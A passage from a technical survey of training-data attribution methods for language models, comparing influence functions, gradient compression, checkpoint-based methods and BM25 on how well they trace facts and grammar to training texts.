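Calculating exact influence scores for a language model requires the inverse of the Hessian and the gradient of every training text. A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns. At two bytes each, its $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries would take up 98 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). The gradient of one text has 7 billion entries and takes up 14 gigabytes, so the gradients for a corpus of three billion documents, about the size of OLMo 2's, would take up another 42 exabytes.

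A program can calculate these gradients one at a time, comparing each with the query's gradient and then discarding it, so it doesn't have to store them all. But calculating a text's gradient takes about as much computation as training on the text, so scoring the whole corpus takes about as much as pretraining the model, and a later query would take the same again. Researchers therefore look for an approximate Hessian that takes little computation to invert, and for ways to shrink the gradients or calculate fewer of them.

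### Approximating the curvature

The formula only requires the inverse Hessian multiplied by the query's gradient. Earlier researchers calculated this product by repeated approximation, without writing out the Hessian. According to Grosse and colleagues, this can take thousands of steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient. Before their work, the largest model analysed with influence functions had 300 million parameters.

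The cheapest alternative is to replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats the curvature as equal in every direction. The score is then the dot product of the two gradients. This has a simple meaning, because one small training step of size $\eta$ on a text $z$ lowers the loss on the query $q$ by about $\eta\,\nabla L(q)^\top\nabla L(z)$. A method called TracIn adds up these effects over the training run:

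$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^\top\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $t$ runs over the steps in which the model trained on $z$. In practice, researchers use a few checkpoints or only the final model, and call the single-model version gradient similarity. TracIn counts the immediate effect of each step but ignores how later training strengthens or erases it. Gradient similarity also ignores curvature, which can give scores the wrong sign.

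K-FAC keeps much more of the curvature. Each linear layer of a language model multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix of weights. At each token, the gradient for that matrix is the product of $a$ and $\delta$, the gradient with respect to the layer's output. K-FAC approximates the layer's part of the Gauss–Newton matrix by averaging the two separately:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(aa^\top)\otimes(\delta\delta^\top)\big]\approx\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big].$$

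The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its part of the exact matrix has about 280 trillion entries. The two factors on the right have 16.8 million entries each, and a program can invert them separately.

K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients. EK-FAC partly corrects the error from assuming independence. It keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one from actual gradients, which takes another pass over the data. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters and found it about as accurate as the older iterative method and far faster. They included only the multilayer perceptron layers, so their scores leave out any influence through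 the attention layers, which carry information between tokens.

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, first compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers. It then estimates the curvature with the autocorrelation matrix of the compressed gradients $g_i$, which is the average of $g_ig_i^\top$ over the training texts. The Gauss–Newton matrix is an average of the same form, but it uses next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions instead of the tokens that actually came next. Sindlinger and colleagues note that TrackStar's matrix only loosely follows the Hessian.

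Chang and colleagues also mix in a matrix calculated from the queries, to suppress what the queries have in common. Their queries were prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and without this step, texts that mimic the template ranked too high. Like the influence contrast, this step would probably lower the rank of the chemistry worksheet in the Mona Lisa example. It also makes a text's score for one question depend on the other questions in the set.

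### Compressing the gradients

If a program stores a compressed gradient for every text, it can answer each later query by computing only the query's gradient and searching the store. The best-known way to compress gradients is random projection, which the TRAK method uses. Random projection multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers, which reduces it to, say, 65,536 numbers and changes the dot products between gradients only slightly.

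For gradients of length 1, the typical error in a dot product is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of values kept. With 65,536 values, this is 0.004, but among several hundred million unrelated texts, the highest-scoring one would reach about 0.02 by chance and rank above any text with a true score of 0.01.

The random matrix is itself very large, with 460 trillion entries for a 7-billion-parameter model. LoGra avoids this by multiplying each layer's gradient matrix by a projection matrix on each side, which reduces a 4,096-by-4,096 gradient $W$ to the 64-by-64 matrix $P_1WP_2^\top$. The two projection matrices have 262,144 entries each, whereas a single matrix for the flattened gradient would have 69 billion. LoRIF saves more space by storing each projected gradient as a product of thinner matrices. In the extreme case, it stores 128 numbers instead of 4,096, but this loses any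 part of the projected gradient that the product can't represent.

TrackStar uses the same two-sided projection as LoGra. With an 8-billion-parameter model, results were still improving at 65,536 values per text, but memory limits kept Chang and colleagues from going higher.

In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) choose the directions from the data instead of at random. They use EK-FAC to select a large set of candidate directions, then find the combinations of these along which the training gradients vary most. For each gradient, they store only the sign of its value along each combination and the average size of the values for each layer matrix. For example, the values 0.5, −0.1 and 0.3 have an average size of 0.3, so the program treats them as 0.3, −0.3 and 0.3. This exaggerates small values and shrinks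 large ones, but the same space can hold up to 16 times as many values as with half-precision storage.

On GPT-2, the method predicted the results of retraining better with 96 kilobytes per text than the other compression methods did with 1,536. For a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it reduced each gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to 115.6 kilobytes. Retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues compared the method's rankings with those of uncompressed EK-FAC on four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. This is a sensible substitute, because on GPT-2 the settings that agreed better with EK-FAC usually predicted retraining better. But the comparison can't reveal errors in EK-FAC itself. The training texts were also supervised finetuning examples, which are much more uniform than a pretraining corpus.

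### Why short texts can score too high

A long or unusual text often has a large gradient, which can give it a high score for almost any query. To prevent this, many methods divide each gradient by its length, so that the dot product becomes a cosine similarity. Suppose a long page has a gradient of length 50 and a dot product of 5 with the query's gradient, while a short page has a gradient of length 2 and a dot product of 1. The long page has the higher raw score, but after division it scores 0.1 and the short page scores 0.5.

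When Chang and colleagues searched a web corpus for texts that state a given fact, this unit normalisation raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.3% to 25%. But while a raw score estimates how much the query's loss would rise without the text, a normalised score measures the text's effect on the query relative to its overall effect on the model. A text with a large overall effect can therefore rank low even if the answer depends on it.

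Normalisation can also favour very short texts, since a single mention of a name makes up much of their gradient. Sindlinger and colleagues traced facts in a model trained on Wikipedia and found that 22% of the top-ten results were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the normalisation, which is plausible, but they don't report a comparison without it. Long, repetitive texts can still rank high. When a model wrongly answered "English" to a question about language, one of TrackStar's top results was a page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in" with various languages, including English.

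### Scoring fewer texts

Scoring only part of the corpus also saves computation. Sindlinger and colleagues drew a random sample of five million sentences from training sets of up to 5.6 billion tokens. A sample can show what kinds of text influence an answer, but like an embedding search, it will probably miss the most influential texts.

Grosse and colleagues instead used a word-matching score, TF-IDF, to select candidates that share distinctive words with the query. This finds the quiz page but discards the chemistry worksheet before the influence function can score it. Preselection by embeddings would similarly discard influential texts that don't resemble the query. To search without this filter, they calculated each training gradient once and compared it with dozens of queries before discarding it. This avoided recalculating the training gradients for each query, but they had to approximate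 the queries' gradients to fit them in memory, and any query they thought of later would have required a new pass over the training data.

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) avoids calculating most of the gradients. It calculates gradient similarities for a small set of texts and queries, then trains an embedding model to reproduce the rankings. Scoring a text then takes only one run of the embedding model, which can have as few as 68 million parameters. In a test with post-training data from Olmo 3, scoring was 35 times as fast as running LoGra on the 4-billion-parameter target model. The time saved made up for the initial training after 25,000 texts, even compared with running LoGra on a smaller model.

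Influcoder imitates gradient similarity, so it also ignores curvature. Kachler and colleagues saved time by calculating gradients only for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the model. They report that results get much worse on kinds of data the embedding model wasn't trained on. That is a serious weakness for pretraining corpora, which contain almost every kind of text.

A researcher can also reverse the calculation by training the model slightly on its own answer and measuring how the loss on each training text changes. This works because the influence formula gives the same score if the training text and the query swap places. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) make one copy of the model more likely to give the answer and another less likely, then rank texts by the difference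 in loss between the copies. Computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as a gradient, so running both copies takes about two thirds as much as a gradient pass. However, each query needs a new pass with both copies, and the method ignores the sign of the difference, so it can't separate texts that support the answer from those that work against it. They tested it only on small models trained on at most 230 million tokens.

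### Following the training run

Most of these methods use only the final model, where the gradient for a fact learned early may be very small. Which texts matter most can also change during training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates influence from intermediate checkpoints and reports that scientific and technical texts become more important later in pretraining.

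MAGIC gives every training text a weight of 1 and treats the whole training run as one calculation from these weights to the final loss on the query. It then works backwards through the training steps to find how a small change in each weight would affect that loss. The result is exact for that training run, even if training stopped early, but using it to predict the effect of removing a text still assumes that the loss changes linearly as the text's weight goes from 1 to 0.

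Working backwards requires the model's state at every training step. Storing every state would take too much space, so the program saves some and recalculates the rest. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) offers a version in which the number of saved states grows with the square root of the number of steps. A run of 100,000 steps would need about 316 saved states. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each state might take 84 gigabytes with optimizer data, for a total of about 27 terabytes. The program saves these states while it trains the model, so applying it to pretraining would mean repeating the pretraining.

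SOURCE is a compromise that needs less compute. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and each text's gradient as constant within a segment, so it needs only a handful of checkpoints. Pythia and OLMo provide them. For open-weight models such as Llama or Qwen, researchers can use SOURCE and MAGIC only on their own finetuning runs.

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2 after finetuning it on Wikipedia text. They retrained the model 400 times on different subsets of the data and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results for 50 queries.

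| Method | Gradients used | Curvature | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | Exact | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | Approximated for each segment | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Final model | Corrected Kronecker factors | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Final model, compressed | Autocorrelation matrix | 0.18 |

MAGIC's lead is very large, but the test used a small model and a short training run. The library's training program is also deterministic, which presumably removed much of the noise that makes ordinary retraining hard to predict. Quirke and colleagues attribute TrackStar's low figure to compression. Unit normalisation may also contribute, because the test sums scores over many texts, and normalised scores don't estimate changes in loss.

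SOURCE and MAGIC are impractical for large numbers of queries. MAGIC's backward calculation starts from the loss on the query, so each new query requires another pass through the training run. Researchers can reduce the number of passes by combining many questions into one query. Quirke and colleagues combined a set of biosecurity questions this way after finetuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens. When they retrained the model without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC scored highest, the loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens. This confirms that the highest-scored tokens affected the loss on the set as a whole, but gives little information about which tokens mattered for any single question.

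### Open tools

EleutherAI's Bergson includes the first public versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. Users can store compressed gradients for later queries, or score texts on the fly without keeping their gradients. Scoring on the fly requires little disk space and no compression, but users have to choose their queries in advance. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows, and storing gradients when there are many queries.

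*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents another library, designed mainly for speed. The library can store a layer's gradient either as a full matrix or as the inputs and output gradients that produce it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the full matrix contains 16.8 million numbers, while the inputs and output gradients for a text of 512 tokens contain 4.2 million. Beyond 2,048 tokens, the full matrix is smaller. The library estimates which form needs less computation for each layer and operation, without making the scores less exact.

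In the developers' own tests, dattri-LLM was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and it handled models with up to 110 billion parameters on four Nvidia H200 GPUs. Each test scored only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, so the results show that the models fit on this hardware but don't establish that scoring a whole corpus is practical.

### The largest searches so far

Chang and colleagues appear to have run the largest influence search of a real pretraining corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through the English part of the web corpus C4, then scored each of its 365 million texts (160 billion tokens) for influence on the model. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. They don't report the computing time, but one gradient for every text should take about half as much computation as the model's pretraining.

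Other studies have used larger models or less computation, but on less text. Grosse and colleagues' largest model had 52 billion parameters, but they could search only a fraction of its pretraining data. The method in *STRIDE* (2026), which estimates influence from the effects of subsets of the data, took 9.9 hours for a model with 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion training tokens. *STRIDE* describes LoGra as infeasible at that size, but Chang and colleagues used the same kind of projection on almost nine times as much text, so feasibility evidently depends on the computing budget.

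C4 is also small by current standards, with about 3.5% as many tokens as OLMo 2's training data. Heo and colleagues took 0.247 seconds to calculate and compress one gradient for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on an Nvidia B200 processor. If pretraining documents take as long as the examples in that test, processing all 3.2 billion would take about 220,000 processor-hours, or nine days on 1,024 processors. The compressed gradients would take up 370 terabytes. Even at the $2 an hour implied by Ai2's figures for older processors, the computation would cost about $440,000. A large laboratory could pay for that, but most outside researchers would still have to choose a small part of the corpus to score.

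## Whether influence scores pick out the right texts

An influence search is worth running only if the highest-scoring texts are the ones the user needs. Researchers have checked this by reading the top texts to see whether they look relevant, by counting how many state the fact in the model's answer, or by removing the top texts, retraining the model and measuring whether its behaviour changes.

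A method can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose the question is again "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" and the grader accepts only a bare name. Suppose also that hundreds of pages in the corpus name the painter, but only ten worksheets teach the model to reply with just a name. The table shows which standards three possible search results would meet.

| Ten texts returned | Look relevant | State the fact | Removing them changes the result |
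|---|---|---|---|
| Articles about the Louvre that mention the painting but not the painter | Yes | No | No |
| Quiz pages that name the painter | Yes | Yes | No, hundreds of other pages remain |
| Worksheets with short answers | No | No | Yes, the model now replies in paragraphs |

The quiz pages are the best result for someone who wants a source for the claim, but the worksheets are better for someone who wants to know why the model passes the test.

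Relevance is the weakest standard, because people can find a plausible link between almost any text and an answer. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) treats a readable pattern among the top texts as only a hypothesis, since shared words, a shared source or a similar structure could produce the same scores. Removal is the most direct standard, but if hundreds of pages repeat a fact, removing any ten of them would not change the model's answer. A more informative test compares the effect of removing one method's top texts with that of removing the same number chosen at random or by a simpler method.

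### Finding texts that state a fact

BM25, the word-matching score that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, has often beaten gradient methods at finding texts that state a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an early test in which Akyürek and colleagues (2022) finetuned a language model on sentences stating facts it didn't already know, then checked which methods could find the sentence behind each fact. BM25 did better than both TracIn, which adds up gradient products over training, and embedding search.

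Larger studies had similar results. Chang and colleagues (2024) found that BM25 was better than their own method, TrackStar, at retrieving texts that state a given fact. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues report that documents supporting the fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Chang and colleagues argued that these results don't show that TrackStar fails, because a text can influence an answer without stating it. An article about Leonardo's other portraits, for example, makes his name a more likely answer to any question about who painted a portrait. They tested this by giving the trained model one more training step on a retrieved text and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer rose, a method they call tail-patching. TrackStar's texts raised the probability more than BM25's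 did, even though fewer of them stated the fact.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of text differ, but the test favours gradient methods, because a dot product of gradients predicts the effect of one small training step, which is what tail-patching measures. Tail-patching also doesn't show what would have happened if the model had never trained on the text. Matlin and colleagues point out that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has learned from it, as with a quiz page that the model has already memorised.

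### Filtering a property out of the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every sentence in which their filter detected it. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. If only the first model got a test question right, they treated the removed sentences as the source of its success and checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences near the top.

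They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. For grammar, each test question is a pair of sentences, and the model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. They tested four constructions:

- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" against "There are all cars";
- words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore" against "I'm playing anymore";
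- the word order of questions, as in "Which girls ran?" against "Which ran girls?";
- reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself".

They ranked the training sentences by influence contrast, the score for the correct sentence minus the score for the incorrect one. The table gives results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Precision is the percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences that belong to the removed set, averaged over the questions that only the full model got right.

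| Construction | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered | Questions used | Precision, gradient similarity | Precision, TrackStar | Precision, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" quantifiers | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| "Anymore" and similar words | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Question word order | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

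K-FAC, which keeps the most information about curvature, did best on all four constructions. Gradient similarity did much better than TrackStar on question word order, although Sindlinger and colleagues call it consistently the weakest method.

The precision figures depend on how accurate the filters are. In a check on 100 sentences per construction, 93% of the sentences that the "there" filter removed contained the construction, and the filter caught 78% of all the sentences that contained it. For question word order, both figures were 62%, so many of the hits for that construction may be false, and some of the misses may be real examples that the filter failed to catch.

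A miss can also be a sentence that helped the model in another way. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but a model could learn from it that "boy" goes with "his" and "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues examined K-FAC's top sentences and found that most of those outside the removed set had a related feature like this. They didn't retrain the model without these sentences, so it is plausible but untested that the sentences helped.

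For facts, they used a benchmark of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it ranked the correct answer first for all three phrasings of the question. They considered only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For each of these facts that the full model knew, they removed all training sentences that named both entities. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that named it without the other.

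| Corpus | Facts considered | Known by the full model | Lost after filtering | Gained after filtering | Best precision in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text (5.6B tokens) | 601 | 113 | 52 | 30 | 35% |
| Wikipedia (4.8B tokens) | 3,221 | 659 | 261 | 158 | 26% |

TrackStar was the best method for facts, with K-FAC close behind. A precision of 35% is far better than chance. The team removed about 8,000 sentences per fact from the openly licensed corpus and ranked them alongside five million others, so random picks would be right well under 1% of the time. But 35% is low for someone who wants to find the source of a fact by reading ten texts, especially since every fact had enough matching sentences to fill all ten places.

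Models also gained some facts after filtering, but removing sentences about a fact can't teach a model that fact. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering removed competing answers, so that a model that rarely reads about Warsaw stops giving it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance probably contributed too, because they trained each model only once and shuffled the full and filtered corpora separately. So some of the 261 facts lost on Wikipedia might also have been lost in a second run on the full corpus.

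### Texts that name only one entity

For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten texts mentioned only one of the two entities in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. If the fact were that Paris is the capital of France, a typical top text would mention Paris but not France. Other top texts expressed the right relation but with the wrong entities, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany.

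These results suggest that the scores are poor at finding texts that state the fact, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the scores find influential texts. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a factual hit only if a sentence named both entities. For the rarer entities, however, they removed sentences naming just one entity as well as those naming both before retraining. The retraining therefore shows that the two kinds of sentence mattered together, but not which kind mattered more. A sentence that names only Paris might have no influence on the answer, or it might be part of the reason the model ranks Paris above other cities.

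Settling this would require removing the sentences with both entities from one corpus and an equal number of single-entity sentences from another, then comparing models trained on each. Removing only the top-ranked sentences would also help. The experiment removed the whole set of sentences with a property, so it tests whether influence functions can recognise members of a set that matters, but not whether the ten highest-ranked sentences matter more than ten others from the same set.

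A further check suggests that the scores partly follow surface similarity. If the scores reflected what the model had learned, the removed sentences should rank higher for questions the model learned to answer from them than for other questions. They usually did, but the difference was small for reflexives and question word order.

### Why BM25 scored 100% and then fell behind

BM25 had 100% precision on reflexives, compared with 30% for the best influence function. It roughly matched K-FAC on question word order and did worse than the best influence function on the other two constructions and on facts.

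The design of the test explains both extremes. For reflexives, the filter removed sentences that contained words such as "himself", and the two sentences in a test pair differ only in that word. Subtracting one BM25 score from the other therefore ranks sentences by whether they contain "himself", and the filter had put all such sentences in the removed set. A perfect score was almost guaranteed, so it is not evidence that BM25 captures how reflexives work.

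The same subtraction puts BM25 at a disadvantage on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" share the word "Paris", which cancels out, so BM25 effectively searches for "France" alone. A sentence about French cheese could then rank as high as one about Paris. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge this and report that BM25 improved substantially when they ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

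A person looking for the source of a fact would normally search for both names, so the main comparison doesn't overturn the earlier finding that BM25 is better for this purpose. For influence functions, the contrast made little difference on facts, "there" quantifiers and question word order, but it was essential for reflexives and words such as "anymore". Needing a contrast is inconvenient because the user must know the right answer and choose a suitable wrong one.

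### Similar answers and similar gradients

Another reason to doubt the top texts is that their gradients may match the query's because the answers have the same form. Existing benchmarks make this hard to detect, because questions that test the same ability often have answers in the same form. General knowledge tests, for example, tend to be multiple choice.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated format from subject. They took five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, mathematics, science and predicting what a program does, and rewrote each benchmark's questions in seven answer formats. In two formats the answer was a judgement such as true or false, in four it was one of four labelled options, and in one it was a structured answer in JSON, a common data format. This gave 35 datasets, some sharing a subject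 but not a format and others sharing a format but not a subject.

For 64 examples from each dataset, they calculated the gradient of the loss on the answer. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples from two datasets $A$ and $B$. Noise in the individual gradients lowers this average, so they corrected it by dividing by the similarity within each dataset:

$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{\hat c(A,A)\,\hat c(B,B)}}.$$

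If the raw similarity between two datasets is 0.04 and the similarity within each is 0.1, for example, the corrected value is 0.4.

Across eight models from four families, pairs of datasets with the same type of answer but different subjects had a corrected similarity of about 0.4. The similarity was near zero for pairs with the same questions but different types of answer, about the same as for pairs that shared neither. This difference appeared in early pretraining checkpoints and persisted through post-training.

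Kim and colleagues found a matching pattern in LESS, a method that uses gradient similarity to choose finetuning examples for a target benchmark. They analysed the top 5% of examples that LESS had selected from a pool of 270,000. For MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, LESS selected examples answered with a letter 3.7 times as often as their share of the pool would predict. It selected examples with step-by-step answers 2.4 times as often for a reasoning benchmark, and examples with short answers 1.9 times as often for a short-answer benchmark.

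The experiment is convincing about average gradients over finetuning datasets, but it doesn't show that gradients don't depend on content. Two trivia questions share a subject area but not a fact, so there is little reason to expect training on one about Leonardo to help with one about the moons of Jupiter. Averaging over all pairs of questions would also hide a strong match between two questions about the same painting. And when the whole answer is the letter B, the loss mostly measures the choice among letters, whereas on an ordinary web page it covers every word.

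Kim and colleagues also used plain gradient similarity, without correction for curvature. TrackStar's extra matrix is meant to suppress what a set of queries has in common, which could include their format. It is not yet known whether the matrix does this well enough, but Kim and colleagues' design could test it.

Format can also be a real cause of a model's score. Kim and colleagues accept that finetuning on examples in the target's format often improves results, but they object to reading LESS's selections as examples of the reasoning skills that a benchmark requires. In the Mona Lisa example, the worksheets did help the model pass the test, so it is correct to rank them highly, but it would be wrong to conclude that they taught the model about art.

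### Attributing a concept instead of an answer

Researchers can reduce this problem by attributing a different quantity. The influence formula works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, not only the loss on an answer. The gradient of that quantity replaces the query's gradient.

For example, a researcher might want to know which training texts lead a model to flatter its users. If the researcher computes influence on the loss for one flattering reply, texts on the same topic or in the same style could rank highly, because the loss depends on every word in the reply. The researcher could instead compute influence on the strength of a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies flattery. This would rank texts by how much they strengthen that pattern.

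Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Concept Influence*. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the usual loss-based scores picked out training examples related to generic concepts in the query, while a concept-based measure found examples of the intended trait more directly. The results depend on how well the measure captures the concept. If the pattern chosen to represent flattery also responds to polite language, the search will return polite texts as well as flattering ones.

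Coalson and colleagues (2025) show why the choice of target matters when removing documents to reduce toxic language. According to Matlin and colleagues, Coalson's team trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on one billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find the documents that most increased toxic output. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

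In one study, document scores mixed together signals such as common function words, unusual words in harmless passages, and language that was actually toxic. The researchers therefore subtracted the gradients of non-toxic queries, which removes part of what toxic and harmless text have in common, as the influence contrast does. They also scored individual tokens instead of whole documents. When they penalised small clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2% of the total, during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to one billion parameters.

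Better targeting probably explains part of this improvement, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because penalising a token during training pushes the model away from it, while dropping a document only stops the model from learning from it. Matlin and colleagues add that they tested the method on only one corpus and didn't show that it beats a low-compute classifier for toxic tokens once the compute needed to calculate influence is included.

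### Whether different methods agree

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested whether twelve methods rank texts similarly. If they did, the choice between them would hardly matter. Four of the methods use gradients, three use the model's internal states, two use separate embedding models, and three, including BM25, use shared words. Schoenegger and Roth finetuned seven open models on each of five datasets and used each method to rank 1,000 random training documents.

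One measure of agreement was the correlation between whole rankings, which was strong only between the two embedding methods. It was negligible even between two gradient methods, plain gradient similarity and a version with a curvature correction.

Their second measure uses pairs of documents. For each query, they fitted a simple model that uses the difference between two documents' scores under one method to predict which of the two ranks higher under another. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it passed 65% only when a word-matching method was paired with an embedding method.

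Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can disagree about a whole ranking and still agree about which of two documents matters more. They suggest this explains why very different methods often perform about equally well in practice. But their fitted model can reverse the order as well as follow it, so two methods that always rank documents in opposite orders would predict each other perfectly.

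The two measures are in fact closely related. One of the correlations they report, Kendall's $\tau$, is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Since the fitted model has a single weight and no constant term, its accuracy should be close to

$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}.$$

An accuracy of 75% therefore corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is near zero, positive and negative values must be cancelling out across queries, tasks or models. A correlation whose sign varies would be a poor basis for replacing one method with another, because the user wouldn't know when to reverse the ranking.

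The low agreement between different kinds of method doesn't depend on this problem, and it supports the worry that selecting candidates by word matching discards many texts that an influence function would have ranked highly. However, most of the 1,000 random documents presumably had little to do with any given query, so much of the disagreement could be about the order of irrelevant texts.

Schoenegger and Roth also read the nearest neighbours of selected examples in Olmo 3's results. BM25 often seemed to match wording that recurs throughout a dataset, such as standard instructions and templates for prompts with an invented persona. Gradient and embedding methods more often grouped examples by the kind of reply. In some cases they put refusals of harmful requests next to statements of the model's knowledge cutoff, though the two share neither topic nor wording.

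This comparison can't establish which method is right, because it has no measure of the true effect. *DATE-LM*, a benchmark by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), instead compares methods by how useful they are for selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best at every task, and simpler baselines were competitive on some. Schoenegger and Roth note that the fact-tracing data includes altered documents, which make the right source harder to find. A method's rank on such a benchmark therefore indicates how well it does that particular task, but isn't a general measure of how well it finds causes.

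### When to search and when to use gradients

Word matching is the better first choice for finding a document that states a claim, such as a source to cite or a copy of a test question. It takes much less computation than influence functions, can cover the whole corpus, and has usually done better at finding such documents. An embedding search works better if the wording may differ, as with the La Gioconda question. An influence function adds little here, because a page that states the fact is useful even if it had no effect on the model.

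Gradients are more useful for comparing two models trained on the same corpus, or two checkpoints of one model, because a search based only on text returns the same documents for both. Methods based on a model's internal states also depend on the model, but they measure similarity between texts and don't estimate what training on a text would do.

Gradient-based methods are also more promising when the relevant texts don't resemble the answer, as with the chemistry worksheets and with grammar. K-FAC found sentences with "there" quantifiers more reliably than BM25 did. BM25 did better on reflexives, but because of how the test was designed.

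Influence functions can also find texts that push a model away from an answer. If the question is who painted the Mona Lisa, BM25 and most embedding models would rank a page that wrongly credits Michelangelo as a good match. An influence function can give that page a negative score, because training on it makes "Leonardo" less likely.

For any of these uses, a list of top-scoring texts is a reason to run a small retraining test. The test should also remove texts chosen at random and by BM25 for comparison, and some queries should ask for the same knowledge in a different format. If removing the influence function's texts has no more effect than removing BM25's, the extra computation for gradients isn't justified.

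## What training data explains about facts, grammar and reasoning

A model may correctly name the painter of the Mona Lisa but not the painter of an altarpiece in a village church. The simplest explanation is that the corpus mentions the Mona Lisa far more often. Famous paintings also appear in more quizzes, in more varied wordings and next to more hints about their painters, so a correlation between mentions and accuracy could have several causes. Researchers can use influence scores to find texts that may have mattered, then retrain the model without them to test whether they did.

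All of this evidence exists for facts. Retraining tests are rare for reasoning, and the best-known influence study of it used models that outsiders can't inspect. Researchers have run many retraining tests on grammar, but only with small models.

### Facts and the names in them

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more of these documents. To test whether the documents were the cause, the team removed the documents relevant to some of the questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a new model from scratch. Accuracy on those questions fell. However, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rewriting History* that removing large sets of documents also changes word frequencies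 and the mix of topics.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) estimated how co-occurrence (two names appearing in the same text) affects a language model's answers without retraining the model. They drew up a causal model of how data statistics could affect the answers, applied it to existing data, and concluded that co-occurrence does have an effect. Sindlinger and colleagues describe this as causal evidence, while Nadkarni and colleagues list it among the observational studies. Both descriptions are fair, because the reliability of such an estimate depends on its assumptions about what else affects the answers.

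Nadkarni and colleagues changed much less of the training data. They took early checkpoints of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, replaced some of the documents that came next, and trained to the following checkpoint with everything else unchanged. Each fact they tested links two names, such as France and its capital, Paris. They counted a fact as learned at a checkpoint if the model got it wrong at every earlier checkpoint and right from that checkpoint until a fixed later point.

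| Documents replaced | Share of the documents in that stretch | Accuracy on facts learned in that stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Those with both names | 0.5–4.7% | Falls, but stays 30.7–66.5 points above the baseline |
| Those with either name | 17.3–43.7% | Falls to about the baseline |

The baseline always gives the most common answer for the relation. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed. In the reverse experiment, the team took documents containing both names from the next stretch of training and showed them to the model earlier, and it learned some facts sooner.

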